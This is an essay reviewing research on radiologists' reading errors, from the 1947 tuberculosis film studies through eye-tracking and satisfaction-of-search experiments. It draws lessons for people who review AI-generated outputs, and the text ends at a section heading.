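# What research on radiologists' errors implies for human review of AI outputs

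## How errors in reading images are defined and counted

Many organisations that use AI systems have a person check the output before anyone acts on it, which raises the question of how many wrong answers that person will catch. Researchers have studied a closely related question since the late 1940s in radiology, the medical specialty that interprets images of the inside of the body. They have shown the same images to several experts, counted how often the experts missed something or disagreed, and tested ways of catching the mistakes. Since the late 1990s, they have also studied experts who work with a computer's answer in front of them.

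Radiology is well suited to counting errors because an image is a lasting record. Brady (2016) points out in *Error and discrepancy in radiology* that almost every decision a radiologist makes can be re-examined years later, which is much less true of other medical specialties. Many other experts can look at exactly what the first one saw. The correct answer also often becomes known later, when a surgeon removes the suspicious tissue or a cancer is found a year after a normal result.

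### What a reader does

A screening mammogram checks for breast cancer in a woman who has no symptoms. It consists of two low-dose X-rays of each breast, one from above and one from the side, according to Cancer Research UK's *Overview of UK breast screening programmes*. The reader, usually a radiologist, compares them with the woman's earlier mammograms and then makes a roughly yes-or-no decision about whether to recall her for more tests or return her to routine screening. England's national guidance, *Breast screening: guidance for image reading* (2024), requires two readers to interpret every case and allows a third reader or a small group to settle disagreements. Most of the breasts that readers examine are normal. In a cohort of 22,673 mammograms described in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026), at least one of the two readers noticed something in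 6.3% of cases, the programme recalled 3.1% of the women, and about 5 in 1,000 turned out to have cancer.

Reading a hospital scan is a more open task. The radiologist receives a doctor's request with some account of the patient's symptoms, then searches a stack of images for anything that matters, whether or not the doctor asked about it. Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, divide the work into four steps: noticing that something may be there, deciding that it is abnormal, identifying the type of abnormality, and arriving at a diagnosis. The last step may have no single right answer. Bruno (2017), in *256 Shades of gray*, gives the example of an abnormal-looking stretch of bowel on a CT scan (a set of X-ray cross-sections) that could equally mean poor blood supply, infection or inflammatory bowel disease. Radiologists also have little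 time for each image. At one institution in 2010, the average radiologist reading CT or MRI had to get through one every three to four seconds, according to *The effects of changes in utilization* (2015).

Checking whether an AI has sorted an email correctly resembles reading a mammogram. Checking a long AI-written report or a large change to a program is more like reading a hospital scan, because the reviewer does not know in advance what kind of fault to look for.

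### Counting errors in 1,000 cases

To illustrate the basic measures, suppose that one reader interprets screening mammograms from 1,000 women, 10 of whom have cancer.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader recalls | 7 | 30 | 37 |
| Reader does not recall | 3 | 960 | 963 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all cases that contain what the reader is looking for, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The 3 missed cancers are false negatives, and the 30 needless recalls are false positives. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader calls positive, here 7 of 10, or 70%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader calls negative, here 960 of 990, or about 97%. These values are plausible. *The screening value of mammography for breast cancer* (2025), an overview of systematic reviews, gives sensitivities from 55% to 91% and specificities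 from 84% to 97% for different types of mammography.

This reader's error rate depends on which women and which errors are counted. The reader missed cancer in three of the 10 women who had it, or 30%. Those three misses are 0.3% of all 1,000 women, and adding the false positives brings the total error rate to 3.3%. A reader who called every woman healthy without looking at an image would have a lower total error rate of 1%, because the only errors would be the 10 missed cancers.

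The table applies to AI review if "cancer" is replaced with "the output contains an error". The answer to the opening question is then the reviewer's sensitivity. A reviewer who correctly approves 97% of outputs may still let through a third of those with errors.

Published error rates for radiologists vary in the same way. Waite and colleagues put the rate at about 33% for images that contain an abnormality and about 4% for the mixture of normal and abnormal images in ordinary practice. The change of denominator explains a good part of the gap, though probably not all of it. If readers really missed a third of abnormalities in daily work, a 4% overall rate would require that no more than about 12% of images were abnormal. That is plausible for screening and much less so elsewhere. In a set of 1,006 bone X-rays studied by Huhtanen and colleagues (2023, corrected 2024), in *Discrepancies between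 Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection*, 41% were abnormal. (The original reports had a sensitivity of 86%, and the missed findings came to 6.7% of all the X-rays.)

Test collections may hold harder cases than daily work does, and everyday counts include only the errors that somebody noticed. Patel, Stanton and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Factors for Perceptual-versus-Interpretative Errors in Diagnostic Neuroradiology*, asked staff at one hospital to save every error they came across, and collected 254 during a period with about 75,000 brain and spine examinations. They attribute this rate of under 0.5% to how their staff found errors and which errors they counted, not to better reading. Bruno's rough calculation also suggests that most errors either do no harm or never come to light. Reports of patient harm in one American state suggest about 19 diagnostic errors per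 radiologist per year, whereas a 4% error rate implies nearly 700.

### What counts as the truth

Every number in the table depends on knowing which women had cancer. The reference standard is the best available evidence of what was really there, such as a biopsy, later follow-up, or the judgement of an expert panel. In screening, it is usually a biopsy for the women recalled and follow-up for everyone else.

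Measured sensitivity depends partly on how long follow-up lasts after a normal result. In the cohort of 22,673, screening found 115 cancers and 15 more were diagnosed within a year of a normal result, giving a sensitivity of 88%. English screening finds about 9 cancers per 1,000 women, and about 3 more appear before the next appointment three years later, according to *Breast screening: reporting, classification and monitoring of interval cancers* (2024). Those figures give a sensitivity of 75%. The two programmes differ in other respects, but longer follow-up can only add to the count of missed cancers.

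Only some of these cancers are reading errors. When English reviewers re-examine the earlier mammograms, they find nothing visible in about 80% of cases, changes so subtle that most readers would have missed them in another 13%, and cancers that most readers would have detected in about 7%. So of the 3 later cancers per 1,000 women, perhaps 0.2 are failures of reading in this stricter sense, and the rest are mainly due to the limits of the test. Similarly, some errors in AI outputs are visible on the page, while others, such as a plausible but false figure, cannot be found without information the reviewer does not have.

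People who know where a cancer was found tend to see it when they look back at earlier images. Brady cites a 1993 study of earlier mammograms from women who later had breast cancer. Reviewers who did not know the outcome found signs of cancer in 41% of the mammograms, and reviewers who did know found signs in 75%. For this reason, under the English guidance, at least two people judge the old images independently before they see the images taken at diagnosis.

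An error is a reading that is wrong according to a reference standard, such as a biopsy or follow-up, while a discrepancy is any difference between two readings. Often researchers have only a second opinion to compare with the first. Brady reports a 2010 study in which three experienced radiologists reread 60 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. They had major disagreements with a colleague's earlier report in 26% of cases and with their own earlier reports in 32%. Bruno argues that this much variation does not prove that anyone made an error, since the images often support more than one reasonable reading.

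The rate at which two readers disagree sets a lower limit on their average error rate. On a yes-or-no question with a true answer, one of two readers who disagree must be wrong, so if they disagree in 8% of cases, their error rates must average at least 4%. Brady lists a study of emergency X-rays that fits this reasoning, in which two readers had major disagreements in 5–9% of cases and each had an estimated error rate of 3–6%. Disagreement sets no upper limit, because both readers can make the same mistake. Burti, Zotti and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging*, therefore warn against treating agreement between readers as a substitute for a reference standard. Their warning applies equally to agreement between a person and an AI.

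### Not seen, or seen and misjudged

Radiologists usually sort reading errors into two groups. In a perceptual error, the reader does not notice an abnormality that is visible on the image. In an interpretive error, which many writers call cognitive, the reader notices the abnormality but misjudges what it means. Patel and colleagues describe an example of each. In the first, the reader of a 55-year-old woman's MRI scan for multiple sclerosis overlooked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, that a later scan revealed. In the second, the reader of a 17-year-old boy's scan for headaches saw a round mass but mistook it for a cavernous malformation, a tangle of small vessels, when it was also an aneurysm.

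Most errors are perceptual. Brady gives the usual range as 60–80% of the total, with the rest interpretive. Patel and colleagues counted 190 perceptual errors (75%) and 64 interpretive ones. The perceptual errors came from shifts with faster reading than the interpretive errors did (6.0 cases an hour against 5.0) and tended to happen later in the shift. Neuroradiologists with five years' experience or less had a higher proportion of interpretive errors. Because the study included no correctly read cases, it cannot show whether fast or experienced readers make more errors overall.

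The split is also cruder than it seems, because without eye tracking researchers cannot tell whether a reader never looked at the abnormality or looked at it for a full second and dismissed it. Waite and colleagues note that in practice both count as perceptual errors. The broad pattern still matters for anyone designing a check, because more knowledge does less for a reader who has not seen the problem than for one who has seen it and is puzzled by it.

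### Telling cases apart, and deciding where to draw the line

Two readers with different sensitivities may differ in skill, or only in how readily they call an image positive. Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. It assumes that each image gives the reader some amount of evidence for disease. Diseased cases give more evidence on average than healthy ones, but the two groups overlap, so some healthy breasts look worse than some cancerous ones. The reader sets a criterion, which is the amount of evidence needed to call an image positive.

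The measure of how well the reader tells the groups apart is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the two averages in units of their spread. In the simplest version of the theory both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false positive rate)

where the false positive rate is 1 minus specificity, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of zero is guessing. The criterion has its own measure, C, which is minus half the sum of the same two z-values. A positive C means that the reader leans towards calling cases normal. For the reader in the table, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.03) is −1.88, so d′ is about 2.4 and C about 0.7. (Psychologists often call d′ "sensitivity", a source of confusion that *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (2021) takes care to avoid.)

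Suppose this reader hears about a cancer that a colleague missed and starts recalling women for fainter shadows. The reader is no better at telling cancers from healthy tissue, so d′ stays at 2.4 and only the criterion changes. By the formula, catching 8 of the 10 cancers instead of 7 raises the number of false positives from 30 to about 59, and catching 9 raises it to about 130.

The standard model assumes a single judgement per image, but a scan can contain several abnormalities in different places, a difficulty that *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) mentions. The distinction between a reader's criterion and their ability to tell cases apart is still useful without the formula. English screening services plot each reader's cancer detection rate against their recall rate. A reader who is high on both may just have a low criterion, whereas one who detects more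 cancers than average with fewer recalls is probably better at telling cases apart. Likewise, someone reviewing AI outputs who rejects more of them after an embarrassing failure will catch more errors, but whether their judgement has improved depends on how many sound outputs they also reject.

### Judging afresh and judging a given answer

A second person can judge a case without seeing the first answer and then compare the two, or look at the first answer and decide whether it is right. English breast screening allows both methods. Its software has a "blind reading" option that hides the first reader's opinion from the second, although paper forms sometimes reveal it. The image-reading guidance cites a 2015 study by Klompenhouwer and others as evidence that blind reading raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. A lower threshold for recall could produce the same pattern, so the pattern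 alone does not show which method better distinguishes cases with cancer from those without.

Hospitals commonly use the second method when a senior doctor checks a trainee's report. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (2026), consultants reviewed 993 urgent CT and MRI examinations that trainees had reported overnight. They found discrepancies in 14.5%, including 5.6% that would have altered the patient's treatment. The count excludes any mistake that a consultant read and accepted.

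Seeing an answer first can bias a person's own judgement towards it, an effect known as anchoring. The tendency to follow a machine's answer over other evidence is called automation bias. Sorantin, Grasser and colleagues (2024), in *Let us talk about mistakes*, advise radiologists to form their own impression before they look at an earlier report or a computer's findings. People who review AI outputs can rarely do the same, because writing their own version of the text or code would take most of the time that the AI was meant to save. They mostly judge the answer they are given, which is easiest when it contains a visible error. An omission leaves nothing in the answer to flag, so the reviewer has to search the source material again to catch it.

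## Experts found to disagree, and a second reading proposed, 1947–1960

The first large measurement of disagreement between expert readers came from a study comparing kinds of X-ray film. In the 1940s, public health services X-rayed the chests of whole populations for tuberculosis, often on miniature film because it was cheap. Nobody was sure how much disease doctors missed on the small images. The US Veterans Administration wanted to know which kind of film worked best, so a team of two radiologists, three chest specialists and a statistician compared the different kinds. Carl Birkelo and the rest of the team published the main results early in 1947. The statistician, Yerushalmy, then analysed the readings in detail in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* (1947).

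### Four kinds of film and five readers

The researchers took four chest images of each of about 1,200 people, the entire population of one Veterans Administration institution. Two were miniatures, one 35-mm and the other stereoscopic and measuring 4 by 10 inches. The other two were full-size, one on paper and one on celluloid, which doctors generally treated as the standard. The five doctors met several times beforehand to agree on their terms. Each then read all four sets alone and, after two to three months, read the celluloid films again. They were to pick out people who should have more tests because their images suggested tuberculosis.

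The readers disagreed widely even on celluloid. Of 1,256 films, one reader called fewer than 60 positive and another called 100. With only one reader, the researchers could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about film. One doctor, whom Yerushalmy calls reader N, found 59 positive cases on celluloid and missed between 24% and 30% of them on each of the three cheaper kinds. When he read the celluloid films a second time, 22% of the cases he called positive were ones he had missed the first time, so most of the apparent weakness of the cheaper films could have been his own inconsistency. The other readers also disagreed with him about which of the cheaper films was best.

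To get round this, Yerushalmy pooled each person's 20 readings, one by each of five readers on each of four kinds of film, and counted the person as positive if at least 11 were positive. Sixty-two people met that test, so each kind of film would have received 310 positive readings if every reader had recognised all 62. Celluloid, the expensive film, received 250 and the other three received 259 each, so it was no better at finding cases. Weber (1947), in the editorial *Evaluating Roentgenographic Techniques*, concluded that the problem was how the film was read, not its size or quality.

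Anyone who compares two AI systems by having one person grade their outputs can mistake the grader's inconsistency for a difference between the systems, a mistake that is also easy to make with reader N's results. Having the same person grade some of the outputs again a few weeks later gives an idea of how much of the difference comes from the grader.

### What the 30% and the 20% are percentages of

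Henry Garland, a San Francisco radiologist, made these results widely known. In *On the scientific evaluation of diagnostic procedures*, Garland (1949) reported that each member of the Veterans Administration team had been astonished to find that he disagreed with his colleagues on apparently simple readings, and with himself on a significant percentage of the films he read twice. Garland also collected evidence that other doctors did no better. In one study, five experienced paediatricians who examined the same children for malnutrition agreed on only 7% of them. A professor of radiology whom Garland knew hoped Garland would stop this research because it was bad for morale.

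The famous figures from this work are that readers differ from one another about 30% of the time and from themselves about 20% of the time. These percentages make sense only as shares of the films that showed signs of disease, or that a reader said did. Lysen (2023), in *Errors and fallibility in radiology*, a history of the period, gives them as shares of "the cases", but in the veterans' study they cannot be shares of all 1,256 films. If one reader calls 100 films positive and another calls fewer than 60, they can disagree about at most 160 films, or 13% of the total. Reader N's 22% is a share of the smaller group, as is the 30% in Garland (1959), *Studies on the accuracy of diagnostic procedures*, which is the proportion of positive films that experienced radiologists missed. These radiologists also called about 2% of the negative films positive.

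Garland made clear that an error rate depends on which films are counted. In his example, the same reader has an error rate of 5% over all the films and 30% over the positive ones. Real readers of the veterans' films showed the same kind of gap. On celluloid, the average reader missed 12 of the 62 majority-positive cases, or 19%, and called 19 of the remaining 1,194 people positive, or 1.6%. That is 31 errors in 1,256 films, or 2.5%. Radiologists usually quote an error rate of 3–5% for daily practice, and University of Texas researchers who reviewed the work of radiology departments in six community hospitals found a mean of 4.4%. These rates also count all examinations, normal and abnormal, so they are not evidence that radiologists do better at work than in experiments.

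Totals can also mislead because misses and false positives partly cancel out. The average reader called 69 celluloid films positive, close to the correct total of 62, despite missing 12 positive films and wrongly calling 19 others positive. Yerushalmy pointed out that this cancelling helps someone who only wants to know how common tuberculosis is, but not someone who has to find the people who have it. A person reviewing AI outputs may likewise reject about the right number and still let many of the faulty ones through.

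Later accounts often get this history wrong. Sorantin and colleagues date the first study of radiologists' errors to 1959, 12 years after Birkelo's report. Health Imaging's *Error rates in radiology have not changed in 75 years* says Garland found in 1949 that radiologists missed important findings in about 30% of chest X-rays, but omits that this figure covers only abnormal X-rays. The article's main claim is that the rate is the same today, but a miss rate depends heavily on how difficult the cases are. Weber stressed that most of the abnormalities in mass surveys were subtle and very small, and researchers since then have chosen their own sets of images, often of quite different diseases. Similar miss rates on such different images are poor evidence about whether radiologists have improved.

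### Why a second reader recovers less than the miss rate suggests

Yerushalmy's data show that two readers working separately both miss more cases than multiplying their individual miss rates would suggest. If each reader missed 18% of cases and their misses were independent, both would miss 18% of 18%, or about 3%.

Yerushalmy wanted to check whether the readers and the films were all about equally likely to miss a case. If they were, and if all the cases were equally difficult, the number of positive readings per case would follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 20 tosses of a biased coin. The results did not fit this distribution. Twenty-one of the 62 cases were positive on every reading, whereas an 18% chance of a miss at each reading would produce only about one such case. He therefore assumed two groups. In 21 cases the disease was so obvious that nobody would miss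 it on any film. In the other 41, each reading had the same probability of missing it, which he estimated at 0.276.

Under this model, one reader misses

41 × 0.276 ≈ 11.3 cases,

which is 18% of the 62. Two readers who never see each other's answers both miss

41 × 0.276² ≈ 3.1 cases.

If all 62 cases had been equally hard and each reader had still missed 11.3, the two readers would have missed only 62 × 0.18² ≈ 2.1 cases in common. The number missed by both is about 50% higher than that, even though each reader works alone, because their misses fall on the same difficult cases. The second reader's skill on the 21 obvious cases doesn't help, because the first reader has already found them.

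The general rule is short. If *p* is the probability that a reader misses a particular case, two equally good readers working separately will both miss, on average,

N × (average *p*)² + N × (variance of *p*)

of N cases. The first term is the simple calculation, which gives 2.1 here. The second term measures how unequal the cases are in difficulty, and adds about one more. In an extreme version, 11 of the 62 cases would be invisible to everyone and the other 51 obvious to everyone. One reader would then miss 11 cases, and two readers, or 10, would miss the same 11.

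The model's two groups are a simplification, since real cases probably range from obvious to nearly invisible with no sharp break. Yerushalmy's statistical test did not reject the model (p = 0.18), but nearly all of the misfit came from cases with 18 or 19 positive readings. There were six of these, and the model predicted about two. The model still gives a good estimate of how many cases a second reader would also miss. Calculated from Yerushalmy's tables, the number of cases that two readers both missed on the celluloid film averages 3.2 across all 10 possible pairs of the five readers, and the model gives 3.1.

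Some of the shared difficulty came from the image itself. In case 542, four of the five readers saw signs of disease on the celluloid film, but none saw them on the paper film. In case 939, there were four positive readings on the paper film, but the disease did not show on the celluloid film. When the radiologists looked at both cases again, they agreed that both people had signs of tuberculosis and attributed the failures to the film or to how the patient had been standing. Another reader of the same celluloid film could have done little to catch the disease in case 939, because it was visible only on the paper film.

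In AI review, too, a second reviewer helps most with errors that a careful person has a fair chance of seeing, and much less with errors that nearly every reader would miss. Running the code or checking the source documents may catch more of the latter than another reviewer would, because it provides new evidence, as a second film does.

### How a majority vote hides the hardest cases

Even these figures probably understate the readers' errors. Yerushalmy had no biopsy or follow-up to show who was ill, so he had to define a positive case by the readings themselves. If most readings missed a case, it did not count as positive, and those misses were not counted as errors.

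Besides the 62 majority-positive cases, 200 people had at least one positive reading: 171 had one to five, and 29 had six to 10. Yerushalmy thought that the positive group had undoubtedly left out people with real signs of tuberculosis, mainly among the 29, who included cases 542 and 939. This did not trouble him much, because he was comparing four kinds of film and such cases were lost at similar rates with each. The omission matters a great deal for measuring readers, as his figures for the celluloid films show when the 29 are added.

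| A case is positive if | Cases | Missed by one reader, on average | Missed by both of two readers, on average | Share of one reader's misses that a second recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 11 of 20 readings are positive | 62 | 12.0 (19%) | 3.2 | 73% |
| at least 6 of 20 readings are positive | 91 | 31.6 (35%) | 16.0 | 49% |

Moving the line nearly doubles the miss rate and cuts the share of misses that the second reader catches from about three-quarters to a half. The second row is not necessarily correct, because some of the 29 people were probably healthy, making a negative reading right, and a few of the 171 may have been ill. Knowing how many would require a reference standard independent of the readings.

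Teams that measure human review of AI often face the same choice, because asking several reviewers may be their only way to find out which outputs contain errors. If they count only the errors that most reviewers agree on, they will overestimate both how much one reviewer catches and how much a second one adds.

### Why dual reading did not spread

An early and obvious remedy was to have two people read each film independently. Weber's editorial repeated the suggestion that at least two people should read every survey film until researchers had solved the problem, and Lysen finds the same idea in Garland's first report. Sceptics could reply that a second reader makes mistakes too. If the veterans' survey had called back everyone whom either of two readers flagged on celluloid, it would have missed about three majority-positive cases instead of 12, but it would have called back as many as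 36 other people instead of 19. Yerushalmy studied dual reading in 1950 and concluded that it reduced errors. He had already argued that it was worth paying for, because a missed case of tuberculosis cost far more than an extra reading. Most later studies, in several countries, also found dual reading beneficial.

Experience and training could not easily replace a second reading. When a group of highly experienced radiologists read a set of survey films repeatedly, their disagreements stayed about as large as before. In the Netherlands, W. R. Griep estimated in 1955 that inexperienced chest doctors needed about three years of training to become as reliable as they would ever be. He also found that two inexperienced readers together could match experienced ones. His test had only five readers, so it is weak evidence, but it suggested that a second reading need not take up a second expert's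 time.

Few services seem to have adopted routine dual reading in the 1950s, though Denmark's tuberculosis researchers described one such routine in 1955. That same year, two radiologists in Britain complained in *The Lancet* that their country was still neglecting the main conclusion of nearly nine years of research.

Lysen suggests several reasons for this, but acknowledges that they are partly speculation. The most obvious is workload, since a second reading could nearly double the hours that doctors spent on each survey. As late as 1969, one specialist in the field wrote that the procedure had never looked affordable in routine radiology. The same objection later made software attractive as a cheaper second reader.

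Cheaper staff were also available. Services already employed many non-physicians, a large share of them women, to take X-rays and keep records, and laboratories were training similar staff to look for cancer cells under the microscope. Radiologists resisted handing over the reading of X-rays, which they continued to treat as a job for medical specialists. Research showing how often experts were wrong had made their standing less secure. It is difficult to judge how much their resistance held back dual reading, since a service that could not afford more doctors might have declined it for that reason alone.

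Lysen gives most weight to a mismatch between the experiments and ordinary work. The calculation in favour of a second reading assumes that it owes nothing to the first. In 1960, researchers at Britain's National Coal Board were planning chest surveys at 25 mines to follow the progress of black lung disease, which miners get from coal dust. They proposed three readings of each film, two by one medical officer and one by another. But the doctors tended to remember films they had seen, even several months later, and above all the doubtful ones. A doctor who remembers his first answer to a doubtful film may well repeat it, so a second reading by the same person is least independent where the survey needs it most. (Reader N had only two to three months in which to forget his films, so his 22% may understate how inconsistent he was.)

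The Coal Board's researchers and others turned to joint discussion, in which doctors look at an uncertain film together. This appeared to reduce inconsistency more than separate readings by different doctors did, and many departments were already doing something similar informally. Over time, "conference reading" became an explicit part of the routine in some services. But consistency is a limited measure of success, because two doctors who discuss a film will usually agree on an answer, whether or not it is correct. They are also likely to discuss only films on which at least one of them has noticed something.

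## Eye tracking shows where findings are lost, from the 1960s

The surveys of the 1940s and 1950s counted missed cases but could not show whether a doctor had overlooked the disease or had looked at it and dismissed it. In the 1960s researchers began to tell these possibilities apart by recording radiologists' eye movements.

People see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, so they inspect an image in jumps and short pauses, called fixations, about four a second. An eye tracker records where each fixation falls and how long it lasts. The total time a reader spends on one spot is the dwell time. To decide whether a reader "looked at" something, researchers must also assume how much a person takes in around the point of gaze. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, call this area the useful field of view and advise caution about any fixed value for it.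 In one study they review, readers detected faint spots in the lung best within 3.5 degrees of the point of gaze, which is about 4 cm on a film 70 cm away. In another, detection fell by half when the spot was 5 degrees away.

Asking people where they looked is a poor substitute for eye tracking. Carmody, Nodine and Kundel (1981), in *Finding lung nodules with and without comparative visual scanning*, cite studies from 1963 onwards in which radiologists reported an adequate search but had never looked directly at large parts of the lungs. Wu and Wolfe describe a similar result with everyday scenes. People viewed a picture for three seconds, then clicked on 12 places where they thought they had looked. They were no more accurate than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked. A reviewer who honestly says they checked all of an AI's report could be just as mistaken.

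### Readers look at most of the nodules they miss

In 1978 Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody published a way of classifying misses that researchers still use. They recorded readers' eye movements as they searched chest X-rays for nodules, small round spots that can be early lung cancers. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes the classification rules and the results.

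| Type of miss | What the eye tracker recorded | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Search error | No fixation within 2.8 degrees of the nodule | about 30% |
| Recognition error | Fixation near the nodule for less than 600 milliseconds | about 25% |
| Decision error | Fixation near the nodule for more than 600 milliseconds | about 45% |

So the readers had looked at about 70% of the nodules they failed to report, and Wu and Wolfe note similar proportions in several later studies. *Perceptual enhancement of tumor targets in chest X-ray images* (Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel, 1993) cites average dwell times of 2.76 seconds on reported tumours, 2.44 seconds on missed tumours and 0.51 seconds on areas with no tumour. Something about the missed tumours held the readers' attention, but they did not report them. *Non-Conscious Detection of "Missed" Lung Nodules by Radiologists* (DiGirolamo, Sorcini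 and colleagues, 2025) found that radiologists' pupils and eye movements also change when they look directly at a nodule they do not report.

The distinction between recognition and decision errors is less reliable than the one between looking and not looking, because it assumes that a long look means the reader considered the spot and rejected it. The cut-off also varies. Donovan and Litchfield (2013), in *Looking for cancer*, used 1,000 milliseconds instead of 600. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, object that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. They describe a study in which radiologists talked through their search aloud. The radiologists' comments indicated that fewer of the misses were deliberate rejections than the dwell times had suggested.

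The usual label of "perceptual error" can therefore mislead, since in most such misses on chest X-rays the radiologist did look at the spot. Similarly, a log showing that someone opened an AI-written document and scrolled to the end can at best rule out a search error.

### A quick impression guides the closer look

Kundel and Nodine proposed that an expert searches an image in two stages. *Visual Search*, a chapter based largely on their work, explains that the radiologist first takes in the whole image in 100 to 300 milliseconds, too little time to inspect any detail. Peripheral vision picks out places that differ from what a normal image should show. The radiologist then looks directly at each place and judges it. On this account, an expert inspects a few places closely rather than sweeping evenly across the film.

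There is good evidence that radiologists can learn something from a glimpse of an image. According to Wu and Wolfe, radiologists who saw chest X-rays for only 200 milliseconds classified about 70% correctly, compared with almost all of the same films when they had unlimited time. After a brief view of a mammogram, radiologists could tell abnormal cases from normal ones at better than chance, but could not say where the abnormality was.

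It is less clear how much the quick impression explains experts' advantage. Donovan and Litchfield showed 30 chest X-rays to 10 people with no training, 20 radiography students and 10 experts. Experts should reach the nodules sooner if a first impression guides their eyes, but every group took more than three seconds on average, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The groups were also about equally likely to ever look at a nodule. Experts did better than untrained people because they were more likely to report a nodule once they had looked at it. With only 10 experts, the study could have missed a modest advantage in speed, but its results fit the evidence that looking at the nodule is not usually the main difficulty.

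### Dividing the film did not help

Carmody, Nodine and Kundel (1980), in *Global and segmented search for lung nodules of different edge gradients*, tested whether making radiologists cover the whole chest film would reduce misses caused by search errors. They divided films into six sections and had radiologists view them one at a time. The radiologists found no more nodules than when they saw the whole film at once, and they reported 37% more false positives. They had become worse at telling nodules from normal tissue, not just more willing to report them.

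The researchers suspected that readers judge a doubtful spot by comparing it with the rest of the chest, where the end of a rib or a blood vessel can look much like a nodule. One radiologist who had tended to alternate between two sections before deciding showed no rise in false positives. Carmody and colleagues then tracked the eye movements of four radiologists searching whole images and counted how often a reader looked at a nodule, moved at least 5 degrees away and came back. Readers did this with 19% of the nodules they reported confidently, 83% of those they reported with low confidence, and 86% of those they looked at but did not report. In a separate test, the researchers told people exactly where to look and varied the viewing time. Detection stopped improving after 180 milliseconds, even for faint nodules, so looking at a spot slightly longer could not replace comparing it with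 other areas.

A team that splits a long AI-written document or program among reviewers could run into the same problem. Each part gets more attention, but a reviewer may need the other parts to judge whether something odd is a mistake.

### A CT scan leaves more unsearched

A chest CT scan consists of about 300 cross-sections, which the radiologist scrolls through. In *Characterizing search, recognition, and decision in the detection of lung nodules*, Rubin and colleagues (2015) tracked the eyes of 13 radiologists as they read 40 scans. The researchers had inserted 157 artificial nodules, each 5 mm across, at random places in the lungs. They counted lung tissue as searched if it was within about 3 cm of where the radiologist had looked.

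On average, the radiologists spent 3 minutes 16 seconds on a scan and searched 26.7% of the lung. Individual radiologists found between 47 and 114 of the 157 nodules. The 3 cm limit seems wide enough, since 990 of the 992 correct detections fell inside it.

*Lung Nodule and Cancer Detection in CT Screening* (Rubin, 2015) reports averages from the same experiment that allow a rough division of the misses. About 25 of every 100 nodules lay outside the searched area. Readers reported 65% of the other 75, or about 49, which leaves 26 that they looked near but did not report. Search errors therefore made up about half of the misses, compared with 30% in the 1978 study of chest X-rays. The size of the increase is uncertain because the two studies defined "looked at" differently, but an increase makes sense because a CT scan shows each nodule more clearly than an X-ray does and gives the reader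 far more to search. *Searching in Three Dimensions* (Drew, Vo and colleagues, 2011) also found that misses on CT were often nodules the reader had never looked at.

Readers covered about three-quarters of the nodules while searching only about a quarter of the lung. This may be partly because a nodule pops in and out of view as the reader scrolls, whereas a blood vessel continues from one section to the next. Knowing where nodules usually occur cannot explain the result, because the researchers had placed the nodules at random.

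Readers who searched more of the lung tended to find more nodules (a correlation of 0.62), but with 13 readers this is weak evidence that the wider search itself made the difference. Another study divided radiologists into "drillers", who keep their eyes on one part of the lung while scrolling quickly through the sections, and "scanners", who look across each section before moving on. Drillers found 60% of nodules and scanners 48%, but Wu and Wolfe think there is too little evidence to recommend either method.

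Most nodules as small as these are harmless, so missing half of them does not mean missing half of all lung cancers on CT. Rubin's review gives sensitivities of 94% and 96% for actual cancers in the repeat rounds of two large screening trials.

### Finding one abnormality makes the next harder to find

In the early 1960s, the radiologist W. J. Tuddenham suggested that readers sometimes stop searching too soon because they are satisfied once they have found something that explains the image. The effect became known as satisfaction of search, and nobody tested it in a laboratory for almost 30 years.

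Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990), in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, took images containing real abnormalities and made copies with an artificial nodule added elsewhere. Readers were less accurate about the real abnormality when the nodule was present, even though that part of the image was unchanged. Later eye tracking cast doubt on Tuddenham's explanation for this effect. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1998), in *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect*, tracked the eyes of 20 radiologists and found that they spent about as long on the abnormalities they missed when there was a nodule (7.80 seconds) as when there was none (7.45 seconds).

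A larger experiment pointed to a different cause. Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (*Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, 2015) had 20 radiologists read 64 chest X-rays twice, once with an added nodule and once without. Half of the X-rays showed other abnormalities of various kinds. The researchers analysed only what the radiologists reported about these other abnormalities, and separated accuracy (d′ in signal detection theory) from criterion, meaning how much evidence the radiologists needed before reporting an abnormality. The nodule had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = 0.93) or reading time (p = 0.58), but the radiologists' criterion became stricter, making them more reluctant to report anything else (p < 0.001).

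When the researchers reanalysed the early experiments with modern methods, they found the same shift in criterion and also a real loss of accuracy. They do not know why this loss has disappeared, but suggest that changes in training and practice may be responsible.

Early stopping may still matter when time is short. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, asked 60 people with no medical training to find faint faces in photographs of forests, with an average of 30 seconds per picture. Participants found a hard-to-see face 58% of the time when it was alone and 48% of the time when the picture also had an easier one. When they missed the hard face, they had searched for 12.8 seconds if they had found the easy one and 16.5 seconds if they had found nothing. Eighteen radiologists who did a shorter version showed a similar drop in detection, from 69% to 50%.

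The experiment's design made stopping early fairly sensible, though, because a hard face was less likely when a picture had an easy one. A third of the pictures with an easy face also had a hard face, compared with half of the pictures without an easy face. Errors in an AI output may well follow the opposite pattern, since a document with one invented reference is probably more likely than average to contain another.

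### Why pointing is only a partial remedy

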